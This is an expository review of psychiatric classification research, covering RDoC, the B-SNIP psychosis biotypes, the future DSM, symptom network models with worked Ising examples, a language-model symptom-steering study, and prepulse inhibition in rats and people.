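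Under RDoC, researchers start with a function of the healthy brain and ask how it goes wrong. They treat each function as a dimension that runs from normal to abnormal, with no fixed line between ill and well. NIMH calls these functions constructs and groups them into six domains.

| Domain | Examples of constructs |
|---|---|
| Negative valence systems | fear, loss |
| Positive valence systems | response to reward, habit |
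| Cognitive systems | attention, working memory |
| Social processes | attachment, understanding other people |
| Arousal and regulatory systems | sleep, daily rhythms |
| Sensorimotor systems (added in 2018) | planning and stopping movements |

Researchers can study a construct through several kinds of measurement, which NIMH calls units of analysis: genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. The RDoC matrix has a row for each construct and a column for each unit, plus a column for laboratory tasks.

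NIMH's *Reward Responsiveness* defines that construct as the processes behind a person's pleasure in a reward: looking forward to it, getting it, and having had enough of it. In one kind of experiment, a volunteer in a brain scanner sees a signal that a quick button press could win money. Activity typically rises in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuit, before the volunteer presses (circuits). The volunteer may press faster than when no money is at stake (behaviour). In another session, scalp electrodes can record the brain's electrical response to winning (physiology), and the volunteer can report on a questionnaire how much they enjoy everyday things (self-report). Other researchers, often working with animals, study the neurons of the striatum (cells), the dopamine and natural opioids that act on them (molecules), and inherited variants that affect either (genes).

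These measurements are useful as a set only if they change together. In one drug trial that Morris and colleagues describe, blocking a type of opioid receptor raised activity in the ventral striatum while patients anticipated a reward, and this increase was accompanied by an improvement in the pleasure they reported. Many constructs have much less evidence. In NIMH's *RDoC Matrix*, acute fear has entries in seven of the eight columns, but anticipation of reward has an entry in only one.

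RDoC made animal research easier because researchers no longer needed a mouse with depression. They could study whether a mouse's response to reward works the way a person's does, without deciding which illnesses it is relevant to. This approach has a limit, as the psychologist Howard Berenbaum pointed out: "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless." Morris and colleagues reply that RDoC doesn't restrict researchers to functions that people share with animals.

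### Insel's announcement and the staff's version

Many clinicians first heard of RDoC in the spring of 2013, a few weeks before the manual's fifth edition, DSM-5, came out. Insel wrote on NIMH's website that the institute "will be re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". The Scientist's *NIMH to Steer Away from New Manual* quotes Insel's description of the DSM as "at best, a dictionary" with no basis in "any objective laboratory measure". Insel wrote that RDoC would transform diagnosis. Journalists and bloggers quickly reported that NIMH had abandoned the DSM.

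David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, conceded much of this. In *Statement by David Kupfer, MD* (2013), he called the promise of biological markers "disappointingly distant" and admitted that psychiatrists had been telling patients to expect them for decades. Doctors still had to diagnose patients while they waited for these markers.

The staff who ran RDoC described it more modestly than Insel did. Cuthbert told Scientific American that the framework would not replace the DSM, which he considered too important to discard, and that he hoped later editions of the DSM would draw on RDoC's findings. Morris and colleagues, including Cuthbert and Insel's successor as director, Joshua Gordon, wrote in 2022 that NIMH never stopped funding studies of DSM diagnoses. They also wrote that RDoC's domains do not by themselves define conditions a doctor could diagnose.

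Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later* attributes much of the confusion to a 2010 paper with Insel as lead author. That paper called mental disorders "disorders of brain circuits" and made circuits the primary focus, and critics objected that it reduced mental illness to neuroscience. Morris and colleagues answer that NIMH chose "units of analysis" over "levels of analysis" to avoid implying that biology comes first, but Psychiatry at the Margins points out that the 2010 paper used "levels of analysis". NIMH staff have since given development and environment the same status as the domains and units. But they still expect evidence of both a brain circuit and a behaviour for every construct, so the critics have a point about which constructs get into the grid.

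### Psychosis biotypes

The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), a research consortium, has made the most developed attempt to regroup patients by biology. It recruited people with schizophrenia, psychotic bipolar disorder, or schizoaffective disorder, which has features of both. Researchers sorted the patients by their laboratory test results, without using their diagnoses, and found three groups, which they named Biotypes. Each Biotype included patients with more than one diagnosis.

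Parker, Trotti and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes*, repeated the exercise with 1,907 patients, 705 of their close relatives and 895 healthy people. Everyone took cognitive tests, did eye-movement tasks and listened to sounds while electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). The researchers condensed the results into 11 "bio-factors". They then estimated in 24 ways how many groups the patients formed, which pointed to three, and assigned patients to groups with a method called k-means. K-means divides people into as many groups as the researcher asks for, even when they vary smoothly with no gaps between them, so the evidence for three real groups comes from the 24 estimates.

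The consortium has replicated the groups in an independent cohort of new patients. *Volume and Tempo*, a 2026 paper on the Biotypes, cites this replication and several comparisons in which the Biotypes accounted for other biological results better than DSM diagnoses did. However, Parker and colleagues substantially changed how they measured the EEG responses. The evidence would be stronger if a team outside the consortium found the same groups with a fixed procedure.

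One comparison used brain structure, which was not used to create the Biotypes. *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* describes six classifiers, each trained to tell one group of patients from healthy people by grey matter density in their scans. The scans came from 557 patients and 251 healthy people. Accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.56 for the three Biotypes, and 0.64, 0.64 and 0.59 for schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder. Average accuracy for the Biotypes was about 0.64, only slightly higher than the average of about 0.62 for the diagnoses they were meant to improve on.

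Biotype 1 did better than that average suggests. Its classifier was the only one of the six that did not also pick out patients from the other groups more often than chance. However, people whose scans looked more like Biotype 1 tended to have had lower general intellectual ability before any illness, and this held for healthy people too. The classifier may partly be detecting a brain feature associated with lower ability in anyone.

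Doctors would most like a biotype to predict how patients will respond to treatment. The one candidate prediction is that patients with low "intrinsic" (background) EEG activity may respond better to clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors usually reserve for patients whom other drugs have failed. Psychiatry at the Margins describes this as still awaiting validation. The Biotypes are clusters of markers, so even if the prediction holds, they could help doctors choose drugs without identifying three mechanisms.

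### Testing the domains against brain scans

B-SNIP tested whether researchers could regroup patients by biology, but not whether RDoC's own domains are the right ones. Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025) tested the domains in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*. They used brain activation maps, which show how active each region was during a task, averaged over a group of people. If the domains correspond to real divisions in the brain, two tasks from the same domain should produce similar maps.

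Quah and colleagues collected 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 healthy participants. They picked 37 maps that covered five of the domains fairly evenly. No map in the collection fitted the domain of arousal and regulation. They then compared four statistical models. Two models sorted the tasks into five groups taken from RDoC, and the other two sorted them into eight groups based on patterns in the data. One model in each pair also included a general factor, a pattern of activity common to nearly all tasks.

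Most of the maps (32 of 37) fitted the RDoC domain to which the researchers had assigned them. But the eight groups derived from the data, together with the general factor, fitted better. When the researchers penalised models for complexity, the eight groups without the general factor did best.

A grouping derived from a set of maps will tend to fit those maps well, so the fairer tests used other maps. On the 47 maps that the researchers had held back, the data-driven model with a general factor again came first on most measures and tied with one of the RDoC models on another. Most of these maps came from cognitive tasks, which might favour a model that divides cognition more finely. The researchers therefore also tested the models on 36 maps that covered the domains more evenly, taken from Neurosynth, a database of brain coordinates from published studies. The data-driven grouping fit these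 maps best too.

The two groupings differed most on cognition. RDoC has a single domain for it, but attention, working memory, processing meaning and understanding other minds each formed a separate group in the scans. The sensorimotor domain matched one data-driven group closely. The general factor is harder to interpret because it consisted largely of visual and motor regions, and most tasks in a scanner involve looking at a screen and pressing a button. The only two maps that lacked it came from tasks in which people pressed a button after hearing a sound. So part of the general factor probably reflects how researchers run experiments, as Quah and colleagues acknowledge.

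None of the four models fitted the scans very well, and scans of healthy volunteers can't show whether the better-fitting groups are the ones disrupted in illness. But the result doesn't seem to depend on the use of group averages. In a follow-up using scans of individuals from the Human Connectome Project, Quah, Pirzada and colleagues found that data-driven models again beat the RDoC models in two independent cohorts.

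The domains did better on behaviour and questionnaires. *Mapping Research Domain Criteria using a transdiagnostic mini-RDoC assessment in mental disorders* tested four domains in a mixed group of patients and healthy people and found that the four-domain model fitted the data well. It compared this model with a single factor and with four unrelated factors, which are easier to beat than a structure derived from the data. The researchers also had to drop some items on reward responsiveness because they contained too much error.

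RDoC's categories may describe how people act and feel better than they describe how brain function is organized. This makes it harder to validate an animal model by matching it to patients on an RDoC construct. If "cognitive systems" covers four separate patterns of brain activity, a mouse and a patient can both have a cognitive deficit but have little underlying brain activity in common.

### Unreliable measures and slow clinical returns

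Placing a person on a dimension requires a test that gives roughly the same result when repeated. As with endophenotypes, an unreliable measure can hide a real cause. Morris and colleagues report that a group NIMH convened to recommend tasks for the constructs found that many tasks lacked basic information, including their test-retest reliability and how healthy people normally score. NIMH offered grants for better tasks in 2018.

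Another complaint is that patients have gained little. Morris and colleagues reply that RDoC never had a completion date, that grants under its funding calls have led to over a thousand papers, and that some of the findings bear on prognosis. In one study, researchers sorted children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder by emotional temperament. The "irritable" group had the most severe and persistent symptoms, and the sorting predicted outcomes better than the usual measures did. In another study, patients with anxiety disorders imagined their own fears while researchers recorded their heart rate and startle response. The patients who reacted least were the most impaired in daily life, so a stronger reaction did not indicate a worse disorder.

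These results are a decent argument for measuring dimensions but a weaker one for RDoC's emphasis on circuits, because temperament and heart rate can be measured without a brain scan. The approach also hasn't yet solved the problems of psychiatric genetics. Morris and colleagues say it's uncertain whether new ways of classifying disorders will give a clearer genetic picture than current diagnoses do.

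### RDoC and the next DSM in late 2026

RDoC still exists, but NIMH no longer promotes it with dedicated funding. In mid-2026, NIMH's *RDoC Funding Opportunities* listed no active funding calls. Researchers may still propose their own RDoC projects, but NIMH (2026) reports that it funded 11% of applications for research project grants in the 2025 financial year, down from 21% a year earlier. By 2022, NIMH staff had already begun to play down the RDoC matrix because they worried that it was becoming another prescriptive system. They asked researchers to treat its contents as examples.

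The American Psychiatric Association is now considering using biology in the DSM itself. In January 2026 its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers on the next edition, which may become the Diagnostic and *Scientific* Manual. The papers propose an assessment in four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, the diagnosis, and problems such as anxiety that cut across diagnoses. Cuthbert co-leads the subcommittee on biological factors. Under this plan biology would supplement the diagnosis. In the committee's example, a doctor records an overactive amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, next to diagnoses of prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress and alcohol use disorder.

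The subcommittee's candidates include the psychosis Biotypes and three others that Psychiatry at the Margins summarises. The first is a raised level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, found in about 27% of patients with depression. These patients seem to do better on certain other antidepressants than on selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the usual first choice. The second is reduced activity in brain regions for cognitive control, found in about 25% of patients with depression, some of whom may also be in the first group. Patients with this reduced activity respond poorly to SSRIs but can benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation. The third is the polygenic risk score. People in the top tenth for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis, but if about 1 person in 100 develops schizophrenia, their risk is still only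 about 2 in 100.

None of these is ready for routine use. In August, a member of the planning committee wrote in *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (Nautilus, 2026) that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, apart from the proteins doctors use to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The biological part of the new manual would therefore start nearly empty. The association set no strict timeline in January, and in October Sears (2026) described the edition as still in planning in *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?*.

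Critics doubt that the plan addresses the right problem. Sears reports on an editorial that rejects more biological markers in favour of attention to patients' experience, relationships and social context. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) argues that the committee has largely ignored whether the diagnoses are valid. If they aren't, a biomarker that closely tracks a DSM diagnosis would have the same flaw.

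A task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, a society of researchers on drugs and the brain, thinks that researchers have less trouble finding biological signals than agreeing on definitions and methods of analysis and getting independent teams to confirm the results (reported in Kuntz, 2026, *ACNP Position Paper Lays Out Roadmap for Biomarker-Guided Psychiatric Drug Trials*). The B-SNIP Biotypes are a fairly good example, since much of the evidence for them comes from the consortium that proposed them.

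## Symptom networks: what follows if a disorder has no common cause

Researchers who look for the mechanism of depression usually assume that a single underlying condition produces the symptoms, much as pneumonia produces a fever and a cough. They assume this whether they start from a diagnosis or from a brain function, as in the Research Domain Criteria. If they are right, an animal with the same condition would be a good model of the illness even if some of its symptoms looked different.

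In *A network theory of mental disorders* (2017), the psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed that mental disorders arise from direct interactions between symptoms. For example, poor sleep makes a person tired and tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, so no separate illness has to cause all three.

### One cause behind all the symptoms

In a common-cause model, each symptom depends on one unobserved quantity, the latent variable, plus an error term for everything else that affects that symptom:

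symptom = loading × latent variable + error

A symptom's loading is the strength of the latent variable's effect on it. Suppose every variable has a standard deviation of 1, and the loadings are 0.8 for insomnia, 0.7 for fatigue and 0.6 for poor concentration. The correlation between two symptoms is then the product of their loadings, which is 0.56 for insomnia and fatigue, 0.48 for insomnia and poor concentration, and 0.42 for fatigue and poor concentration.

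In the model, the errors are unrelated, so the latent variable accounts for all of these correlations. Among people with the same level of the latent variable, the symptoms are therefore independent, and knowing that one of these people sleeps badly doesn't help to predict whether that person is tired. The model also rules out any effect of one symptom on another, just as cough medicine doesn't bring down a fever.

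### Symptoms that keep one another going

*Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) describes how insomnia could lead to fatigue, then to poor concentration, depressed mood and self-reproach. These five symptoms are enough for a diagnosis of major depression. If self-reproach then keeps the person awake, the symptoms form a loop and can continue after the original trigger has gone.

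On this view, people are vulnerable to depression if their symptoms are strongly connected. One person feels tired after a single bad night, another only after four. Cramer and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 14 symptoms, using connection strengths and thresholds that they estimated from a Virginia study of 8,973 twins. At each step, a symptom receives input from the symptoms that were active one step earlier:

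input = sum of the connection strengths from active symptoms

probability that the symptom is active = 1 / (1 + e^(threshold − input))

A symptom whose input equals its threshold has a 50% chance of being active. The chance rises to 88% if the input is 2 units above the threshold and falls to 12% if it is 2 units below.

Cramer and colleagues multiplied all the connection strengths by 0.8, 1.1 or 2 to make a weak, a medium and a strong network, and started each with no symptoms. The weak network never had more than about seven symptoms at once and recovered without help. The medium network developed more symptoms but also recovered. The strong network soon entered a depressed state and stayed there.

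They then added stress to every symptom's input, slowly raising and lowering it. In the weak network, the number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly. The strong network jumped from few symptoms to nearly all of them when stress reached about 2 on the simulation's arbitrary scale, and it recovered only when stress fell to about −4. This lag, called hysteresis, would explain why a depression set off by marital problems might not end when those problems are solved.

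The simulation shows that loops between symptoms could maintain a depression, but not that they do. Cramer and colleagues derived the connection strengths from differences between people and chose the multipliers themselves.

### A network of three symptoms

The standard network model for yes-or-no symptoms is the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Each symptom x is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the probability of any combination of symptoms is:

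P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ τᵢxᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

Here τᵢ is symptom i's own tendency to be present, and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between symptoms i and j. The second sum covers each pair once. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) works through an example with three variables, which can stand for insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration. Every τ is −0.1, so each symptom is slightly more likely to be absent than present. Fatigue has a connection of 0.5 with both insomnia and poor concentration, which have no connection with each other.

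If all three symptoms are absent, the exponent is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3, and e^1.3 is 3.67. Adding up the corresponding values for all eight combinations of symptoms gives Z = 10.44, so the probability of having no symptoms is 3.67/10.44, or 0.35.

| Insomnia | Fatigue | Poor concentration | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.351 |
| yes | no | no | 0.106 |
| no | yes | no | 0.039 |
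| no | no | yes | 0.106 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.087 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.087 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.032 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.193 |

About 19% of people have all three symptoms. Without the connections, only 9% would.

Poor concentration affects 54% of people with insomnia and 33% of people without it, although the two symptoms have no direct connection. Among people with fatigue, 69% concentrate poorly whether or not they have insomnia, and among people without fatigue, 23% do either way. Knowing whether someone has insomnia therefore doesn't help predict poor concentration once we know whether they have fatigue.

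### Why a survey can't settle the question

Epskamp and colleagues show that a model with two latent variables can produce exactly the same table. One variable raises the chance of all three symptoms, and the other makes insomnia more likely and poor concentration less likely, or the reverse. Since the eight probabilities are identical, surveying more people would not help a researcher choose between the models. Every Ising network has an equivalent latent-variable model, so the same problem arises for all of them.

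The equivalent model may be strange, though, because few psychologists would propose two hidden causes to explain three symptoms. Most would propose one, and a model with one latent variable differs from a network in which many connections are missing. In the earlier example with loadings, controlling for fatigue reduces the correlation between insomnia and poor concentration from 0.48 to 0.33. The correlation would fall to zero if insomnia affected concentration only through fatigue. With one latent variable, it never quite reaches zero, because the other symptoms measure that variable imperfectly.

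A large survey can therefore count against a particular common-cause model, but a network with missing connections is not by itself good evidence for the network theory. Many estimation methods remove weak connections on the assumption that the true network has few connections. Epskamp, Kruis and Marsman (2017) point out in *Estimating psychopathological networks* that finding few connections with such a method doesn't show that the assumption was right.

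### Interventions that would separate the models

The two models of insomnia, fatigue and concentration make different predictions about treatment. Suppose a treatment cured everyone's insomnia and had no other direct effect. If the connections are causal and work in both directions, the share of people with poor concentration would fall from 42%, the figure in the table, to 33%. In the equivalent latent-variable model it would stay at 42%, because insomnia is only a sign of the underlying condition.

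Epskamp and colleagues propose this kind of test for insomnia and feelings of worthlessness. It requires a treatment that targets only one symptom, which is hard to find. A sleeping pill can leave people drowsy the next day, and therapy for insomnia may also relieve whatever is causing the depression. The pattern of improvement might still distinguish a common cause from a network. A treatment that acted on the common cause should improve each symptom in proportion to its loading on that cause, whereas one that worked through a network should have the largest effect on the symptoms most strongly connected to insomnia.

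Some evidence can't distinguish the network model from the common-cause model. Insomnia causes bags under the eyes, for example, but both models allow a symptom to have effects outside the disorder. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* criticises network theorists for treating a link between symptoms as causal because it "makes sense". Relying on intuition is reasonable for insomnia and fatigue, which most people have experienced, but much less so for hallucinations and delusions.

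### Models that combine both

A disorder could also have both a common cause and a symptom network. In one kind of hybrid model, a latent variable produces part of each symptom, and the remaining parts are connected to one another. An infection might cause both poor sleep and fatigue, while the poor sleep makes the fatigue worse. In another kind, the latent variables form a network, as when depression and anxiety increase each other.

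The second simulation by Cramer and colleagues combines a common cause with a symptom network. Stress acts on all 14 symptoms at once, and the network determines whether they persist when stress falls.

Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, argue that researchers should treat latent variable models and network models as complementary. They also distinguish both from a common-effect model, in which the observed variables determine the latent one, as income and education determine socioeconomic status. Treating the models as complementary is sensible for data analysis, but a treatment trial would still have to establish which causes are operating.

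### The dispute over replication

Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, compared four kinds of network for symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety in two very similar samples. Only 13–21% of the connections appeared consistently. They thought measurement error was a likely reason, since single symptoms are hard to measure accurately.

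Forbes and colleagues concluded that psychopathology networks have limited replicability. Borsboom and colleagues challenged this in a reanalysis, *False alarm?* (2017). Forbes and colleagues replied in *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility* that other findings supported their conclusion.

In 2019 Forbes and colleagues tested again whether symptom networks replicate, in *Quantifying the Reliability and Replicability of Psychopathology Network Characteristics*. They compared networks from two waves of data on 403 people and reanalysed four networks of post-traumatic stress symptoms. The usual checks suggested that the networks were stable and consistent, but between 39% and 49% of the connections in each network failed to replicate in pairwise comparisons.

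*On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics* (2021) objected that the estimates had been compared without their margins of error. Under such a comparison, a connection with a strength of 0.08 in one sample and zero in another counts as a failure to replicate, even if both samples are compatible with a true value of 0.04.

This is a fair objection, but it applies equally to researchers who interpreted individual connections without checking how uncertain they were. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) has since measured that uncertainty in 293 networks from 126 published papers. For each possible connection, the researchers calculated how much more probable the data were with the connection than without it, or the reverse. A ratio above 10 counted as strong evidence that the connection was present or absent. Fewer than 20% of the connections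 had strong evidence, about half had weak evidence, and a third had inconclusive evidence.

Networks from larger samples had stronger support, and weak evidence for a connection doesn't mean that it is wrong. In a reanalysis of data on post-traumatic stress, *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* found great uncertainty about the network as a whole but good evidence for parts of it. Forbes and colleagues were right that many published connections deserved little confidence, though much of the problem seems to be too little data.

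### Following patients over time

Borsboom's theory concerns what happens inside one person, while most of these networks describe differences between people. Tired people may tend to sleep badly even if a bad night has little effect on how tired someone feels the next day. Some researchers therefore estimate a separate network for each person from repeated questionnaires. *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models to the network theory* relates such networks to the theory's claim that a person's symptom network reflects their tendency to develop a disorder. The paper also cautions that a researcher can fit a network without assuming that any of its connections are causal.

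The theory predicts a warning sign before a relapse. In the simulation by Cramer and colleagues, the strong network recovered more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approached the jump into depression, so its state at one moment became more similar to its state at the moment before. They cite a study of a single patient with depression that found the same warning sign.

The ranking of symptoms by the strength of their connections can be unstable, which matters because the top-ranked symptom seems to be the one therapists should treat first. *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy* used data from 29 German university clinics to compare networks before and after treatment for social anxiety. The stronger connections were fairly stable, but the ranking of symptoms was not. Before treatment, the researchers could drop up to 36% of patients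 and still get a similar ranking. After treatment, they could drop up to 5% of the patients who had recovered and 0% of those who had not.

Even more stable rankings would not show that the connections are causal. A therapy that acted on a common cause could also change how symptoms correlate, so comparing those correlations before and after treatment can't replace a trial that targets one symptom.

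### What an animal model would have to reproduce

The three simulated networks had the same symptoms, thresholds and pattern of connections, and differed only in connection strength. Without outside stress, only the strongly connected network stayed depressed. If depression works this way, an animal could match patients on every component and still not reproduce the disorder, because its components affect one another too weakly.

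An animal can be a valid model of one link in a symptom network without being a model of the whole disorder. If keeping a mouse awake impairs its attention by the same mechanism as in people, the mouse is a valid model of the link between sleep loss and poor attention. To be a model of depression, it would also need the links that keep the disorder going. A drug that restored the mouse's attention might do little for a patient whose other symptoms keep bringing the attention problem back, or it might help a great deal by breaking the loop in which the symptoms sustain each other.

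Loops also undermine the shortcut in Steel's comparative process tracing of checking a late stage of the mechanism and skipping the earlier ones. In a network, later symptoms feed back into earlier ones, and one symptom can affect another by several routes, so there may be no single stage that researchers can check in place of the rest.

### A symptom network in language models

Researchers can intervene on one component of a language model at a time, which is hard to do with patients. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues, including Borsboom, did this in twelve openly available models. They chose twelve symptoms in opposing pairs from depression and mania, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity, and found an activation direction for each.

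Lee and colleagues then asked each model the same 30 questions about these symptoms over 50 rounds. For each question, the model saw only its answers to the other 29 questions from the previous round. For the first 25 rounds, they steered the model along one symptom's direction. Other symptoms of the same disorder also became active, and many remained active after the steering stopped. Links between depression and mania were weaker and mostly negative. Symptoms spread and persisted more in larger models.

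The task itself creates much of the loop. Once steering stops, only the earlier answers carry its effect forward, and language models tend to continue a text consistently. A model given 29 gloomy answers will probably write another. Lee and colleagues accept that consistency could explain many of their results, but they think a further experiment counts against it. An instruction to answer normally reduced symptoms less when several were active together than when only one was. They argue that consistency should have produced the opposite result, which they did find in most of the models with fewer than 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

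The experiment is good evidence that these models have learned which symptoms go together and that, in this task, one symptom can set off another. It is much weaker evidence that the models share a mechanism with depressed patients. Lee and colleagues left out symptoms that are harder to express as a statement, such as impaired attention, and it is still unclear whether such loops maintain depression in people.

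## Prepulse inhibition, fear extinction and other measures shared across species

To check whether an animal reproduces one part of an illness, researchers have to measure the same function in animals and patients. A mouse can't describe its mood or follow instructions, so they look for tests that require neither and that they can run almost identically in both species.

The same test can measure different things in different species. The procedures match if the animal and the person receive the same stimuli with the same timing, and researchers score their responses the same way. The circuits match if the same brain connections and chemistry produce the score. A mouse going deaf will do badly on a test that uses quiet sounds, while a patient with schizophrenia may get the same low score with normal hearing. We would then learn nothing about the patient from a treatment that restored the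 mouse's score.

Researchers often compare circuits by giving both species the same drug. If the circuits match, the drug should move scores in both species in the same direction.

### Prepulse inhibition of startle

A sudden loud noise makes a person blink and a rat flinch. If a much quieter sound comes a fraction of a second before the noise, the startle is weaker. Researchers call this effect prepulse inhibition (PPI) and the quieter sound the prepulse. PPI needs no training and appears in every mammal species tested. Many researchers think it occurs because the brain protects its processing of the first sound from interruption by the second, an ability they call sensorimotor gating.

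Swerdlow, Light and colleagues (2014) describe a typical human version of the test in *Deficient prepulse inhibition in schizophrenia detected by the multi-site COGS*. Volunteers listened to steady background noise at 70 decibels while electrodes recorded the muscle that closes the eyelid. Bursts of noise at 115 decibels made them blink. On some trials a prepulse, 15 decibels louder than the background, began 30, 60 or 120 milliseconds before the burst. The session took under 24 minutes. With rats, researchers use similar sounds and measure the downward force of the animal's flinch.

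The score compares the trials with a prepulse to the trials without one:

%PPI = 100 × (1 − startle with prepulse ÷ startle alone)

If a person's blink averages 200 units after the loud noise alone and 120 units when a prepulse comes before the noise, PPI is 100 × (1 − 120/200), or 40%.

Because the score is a ratio, it can change even if the response after a prepulse does not. If a drug weakens the blink to the loud noise alone from 200 units to 150 and leaves the blink after a prepulse at 120, PPI falls from 40% to 20%, which looks like a loss of gating. Swerdlow and colleagues had to rule out something similar, because their patients with schizophrenia startled less than healthy volunteers did. When they compared subgroups with similar startle responses, the difference in PPI remained.

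### The circuit in rats and in people

The startle reflex runs through the pons, a part of the brainstem that passes the signal from the ear to the muscles. The prepulse briefly inhibits the pons, so the loud noise that follows has less effect. Regions higher in the brain adjust the strength of this inhibition. In rats, damaging or drugging the prefrontal cortex, hippocampus, thalamus or nucleus accumbens (part of the striatum) can reduce PPI. Many of these regions also feature in theories of schizophrenia, which is one reason the test became popular.

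There is much less evidence that people use the same circuit. Naysmith, Kumari and Williams (2021), in *Neural mapping of prepulse‐induced startle reflex modulation*, found only ten brain-imaging studies. Nine of them reported activity in the thalamus, striatum and frontal lobes of healthy people during PPI, as expected from the rat work. Three found weaker activity in this circuit in patients with schizophrenia, and two found the same in patients with Tourette syndrome.

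These studies were very small, and they disagree on details. One used puffs of air instead of sounds to compare seven men with schizophrenia and six healthy men, and found that activity in the healthy men's thalamus rose during PPI. Another, which tested 16 healthy people with sounds, found that it fell. Many of the studies also didn't measure blinks in the scanner, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the prepulse had weakened the startle. Neal Swerdlow, who helped to work out the rat circuit, later described a 1992 account of that circuit as "highly speculative and based on paper-thin empirical data", though it proved a fairly good guide to later research.

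Even the timing differs between species. If the gap between the prepulse and the startling sound is long enough, the prepulse strengthens the startle. Naysmith and colleagues report that this takes a gap of more than half a second in people, but that the effect peaks at 100 milliseconds in hamsters and below 50 in mice. An interval that weakens startle in a person may therefore strengthen it in a mouse.

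Attention is another difference between the human and rat tests. Healthy people show more PPI when researchers ask them to listen for the prepulse than when they ask them to ignore it. Researchers can't give rats that instruction, and they can't rule out that volunteers given no instructions are listening for the prepulse anyway.

Drug studies give the clearest evidence of a mismatch between rats and people. Ketamine and phencyclidine block the NMDA receptor, one of the brain's receptors for the signalling chemical glutamate. Both drugs can cause psychosis-like symptoms in healthy people, and both reduce PPI in rats. But ketamine increased PPI in two studies of healthy volunteers, which weakens the case for using rats given the drug as a model of schizophrenia.

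Memantine, a weaker blocker of the same receptor, increases PPI in both species, but researchers saw the increase at intervals of 10 to 30 milliseconds in rats and 120 milliseconds in people. The drug's effects in the two species can therefore match if researchers choose a suitable interval for each, which weakens the claim that the two tests are the same.

The chemistry of PPI also varies within a species. The gene *COMT* codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the drug tolcapone blocks that enzyme. Tolcapone raised PPI in healthy people with two copies of the more active version of the gene, whose PPI was low, and lowered it in those with two copies of the less active version, whose PPI was high. Strains of rat also differ in how their PPI responds to the same drug. A description of the PPI circuit is therefore an average over individuals, and a laboratory that uses one inbred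 strain may be studying an unusual version of the circuit.

### PPI in patients and their relatives

In 1978 the psychiatrist David Braff and colleagues reported that patients with schizophrenia had less PPI than healthy people. *Meta-Analysis of Sensorimotor Gating Deficits in Patients With Schizophrenia* (San-Martin, Castro and colleagues, 2020) pooled 67 studies that made the same comparison, with 4,290 patients and 3,685 healthy people. Patients' PPI was lower by 0.50 standard deviations at an interval of 60 milliseconds and by 0.44 at 120 milliseconds.

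A difference of half a standard deviation is moderate. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 31% of healthy people score below the average patient. The difference is easily large enough for a research finding, but the groups overlap far too much for the measure to work as a diagnostic test.

The true difference may also be smaller. Swerdlow and colleagues reported results from the Consortium on the Genetics of Schizophrenia (COGS), which trained staff at five American sites to run the test the same way. Among 884 people, patients scored only 0.15 standard deviations lower at 60 milliseconds and did not differ significantly at 30 or 120. Results ranged from a deficit of 0.69 at one site to slightly higher PPI in patients at another.

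Who took part probably explains some of this shrinkage. Men have more PPI than women, and most of the patients were men, while most of the healthy volunteers at four of the five sites were women, which would hide some of the deficit. The deficit was 0.30 for women and 0.13 for men, so sex can't explain all of the shrinkage. Many patients were also taking newer (second-generation) antipsychotics, and the deficit was largest in patients who were not. San-Martin and colleagues likewise found that results varied with sample size, the proportion of men, the source of the healthy volunteers and the continent.

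If low PPI reflected inherited risk, healthy relatives of patients should show it too. Garcia and colleagues' 2026 review still lists a deficit in first-degree relatives, and individual studies have reported one. But *Neurophysiology in psychosis*, a 2022 review, cites pooled data in which relatives showed no deficit. The pooled data deserve more weight, since a few small studies would likely report a deficit even if relatives had normal PPI.

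The same review reports a deficit of 0.62 in people at clinical high risk, who typically have mild or brief psychotic symptoms. This is larger than the deficit in patients, perhaps because fewer people at high risk take antipsychotics. Together the two results suggest that PPI falls as psychosis approaches and isn't simply a trait shared by family members. That would make PPI a poor endophenotype by the usual criteria. PPI is also only modestly heritable, at about 32% according to *A Cross-Species Systems Genetics Analysis Links APBB1IP as a Candidate for Schizophrenia* (Ashbrook, Cahill and Hager, 2019).

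Low PPI is not specific to schizophrenia either. Researchers have found it in OCD, Tourette syndrome, Huntington's disease, fragile X syndrome and children who wet the bed. *Prepulse inhibition* (2021), a summary by Neuroscience Research Australia, reports a small reduction in PPI in people with bipolar disorder, even between episodes.

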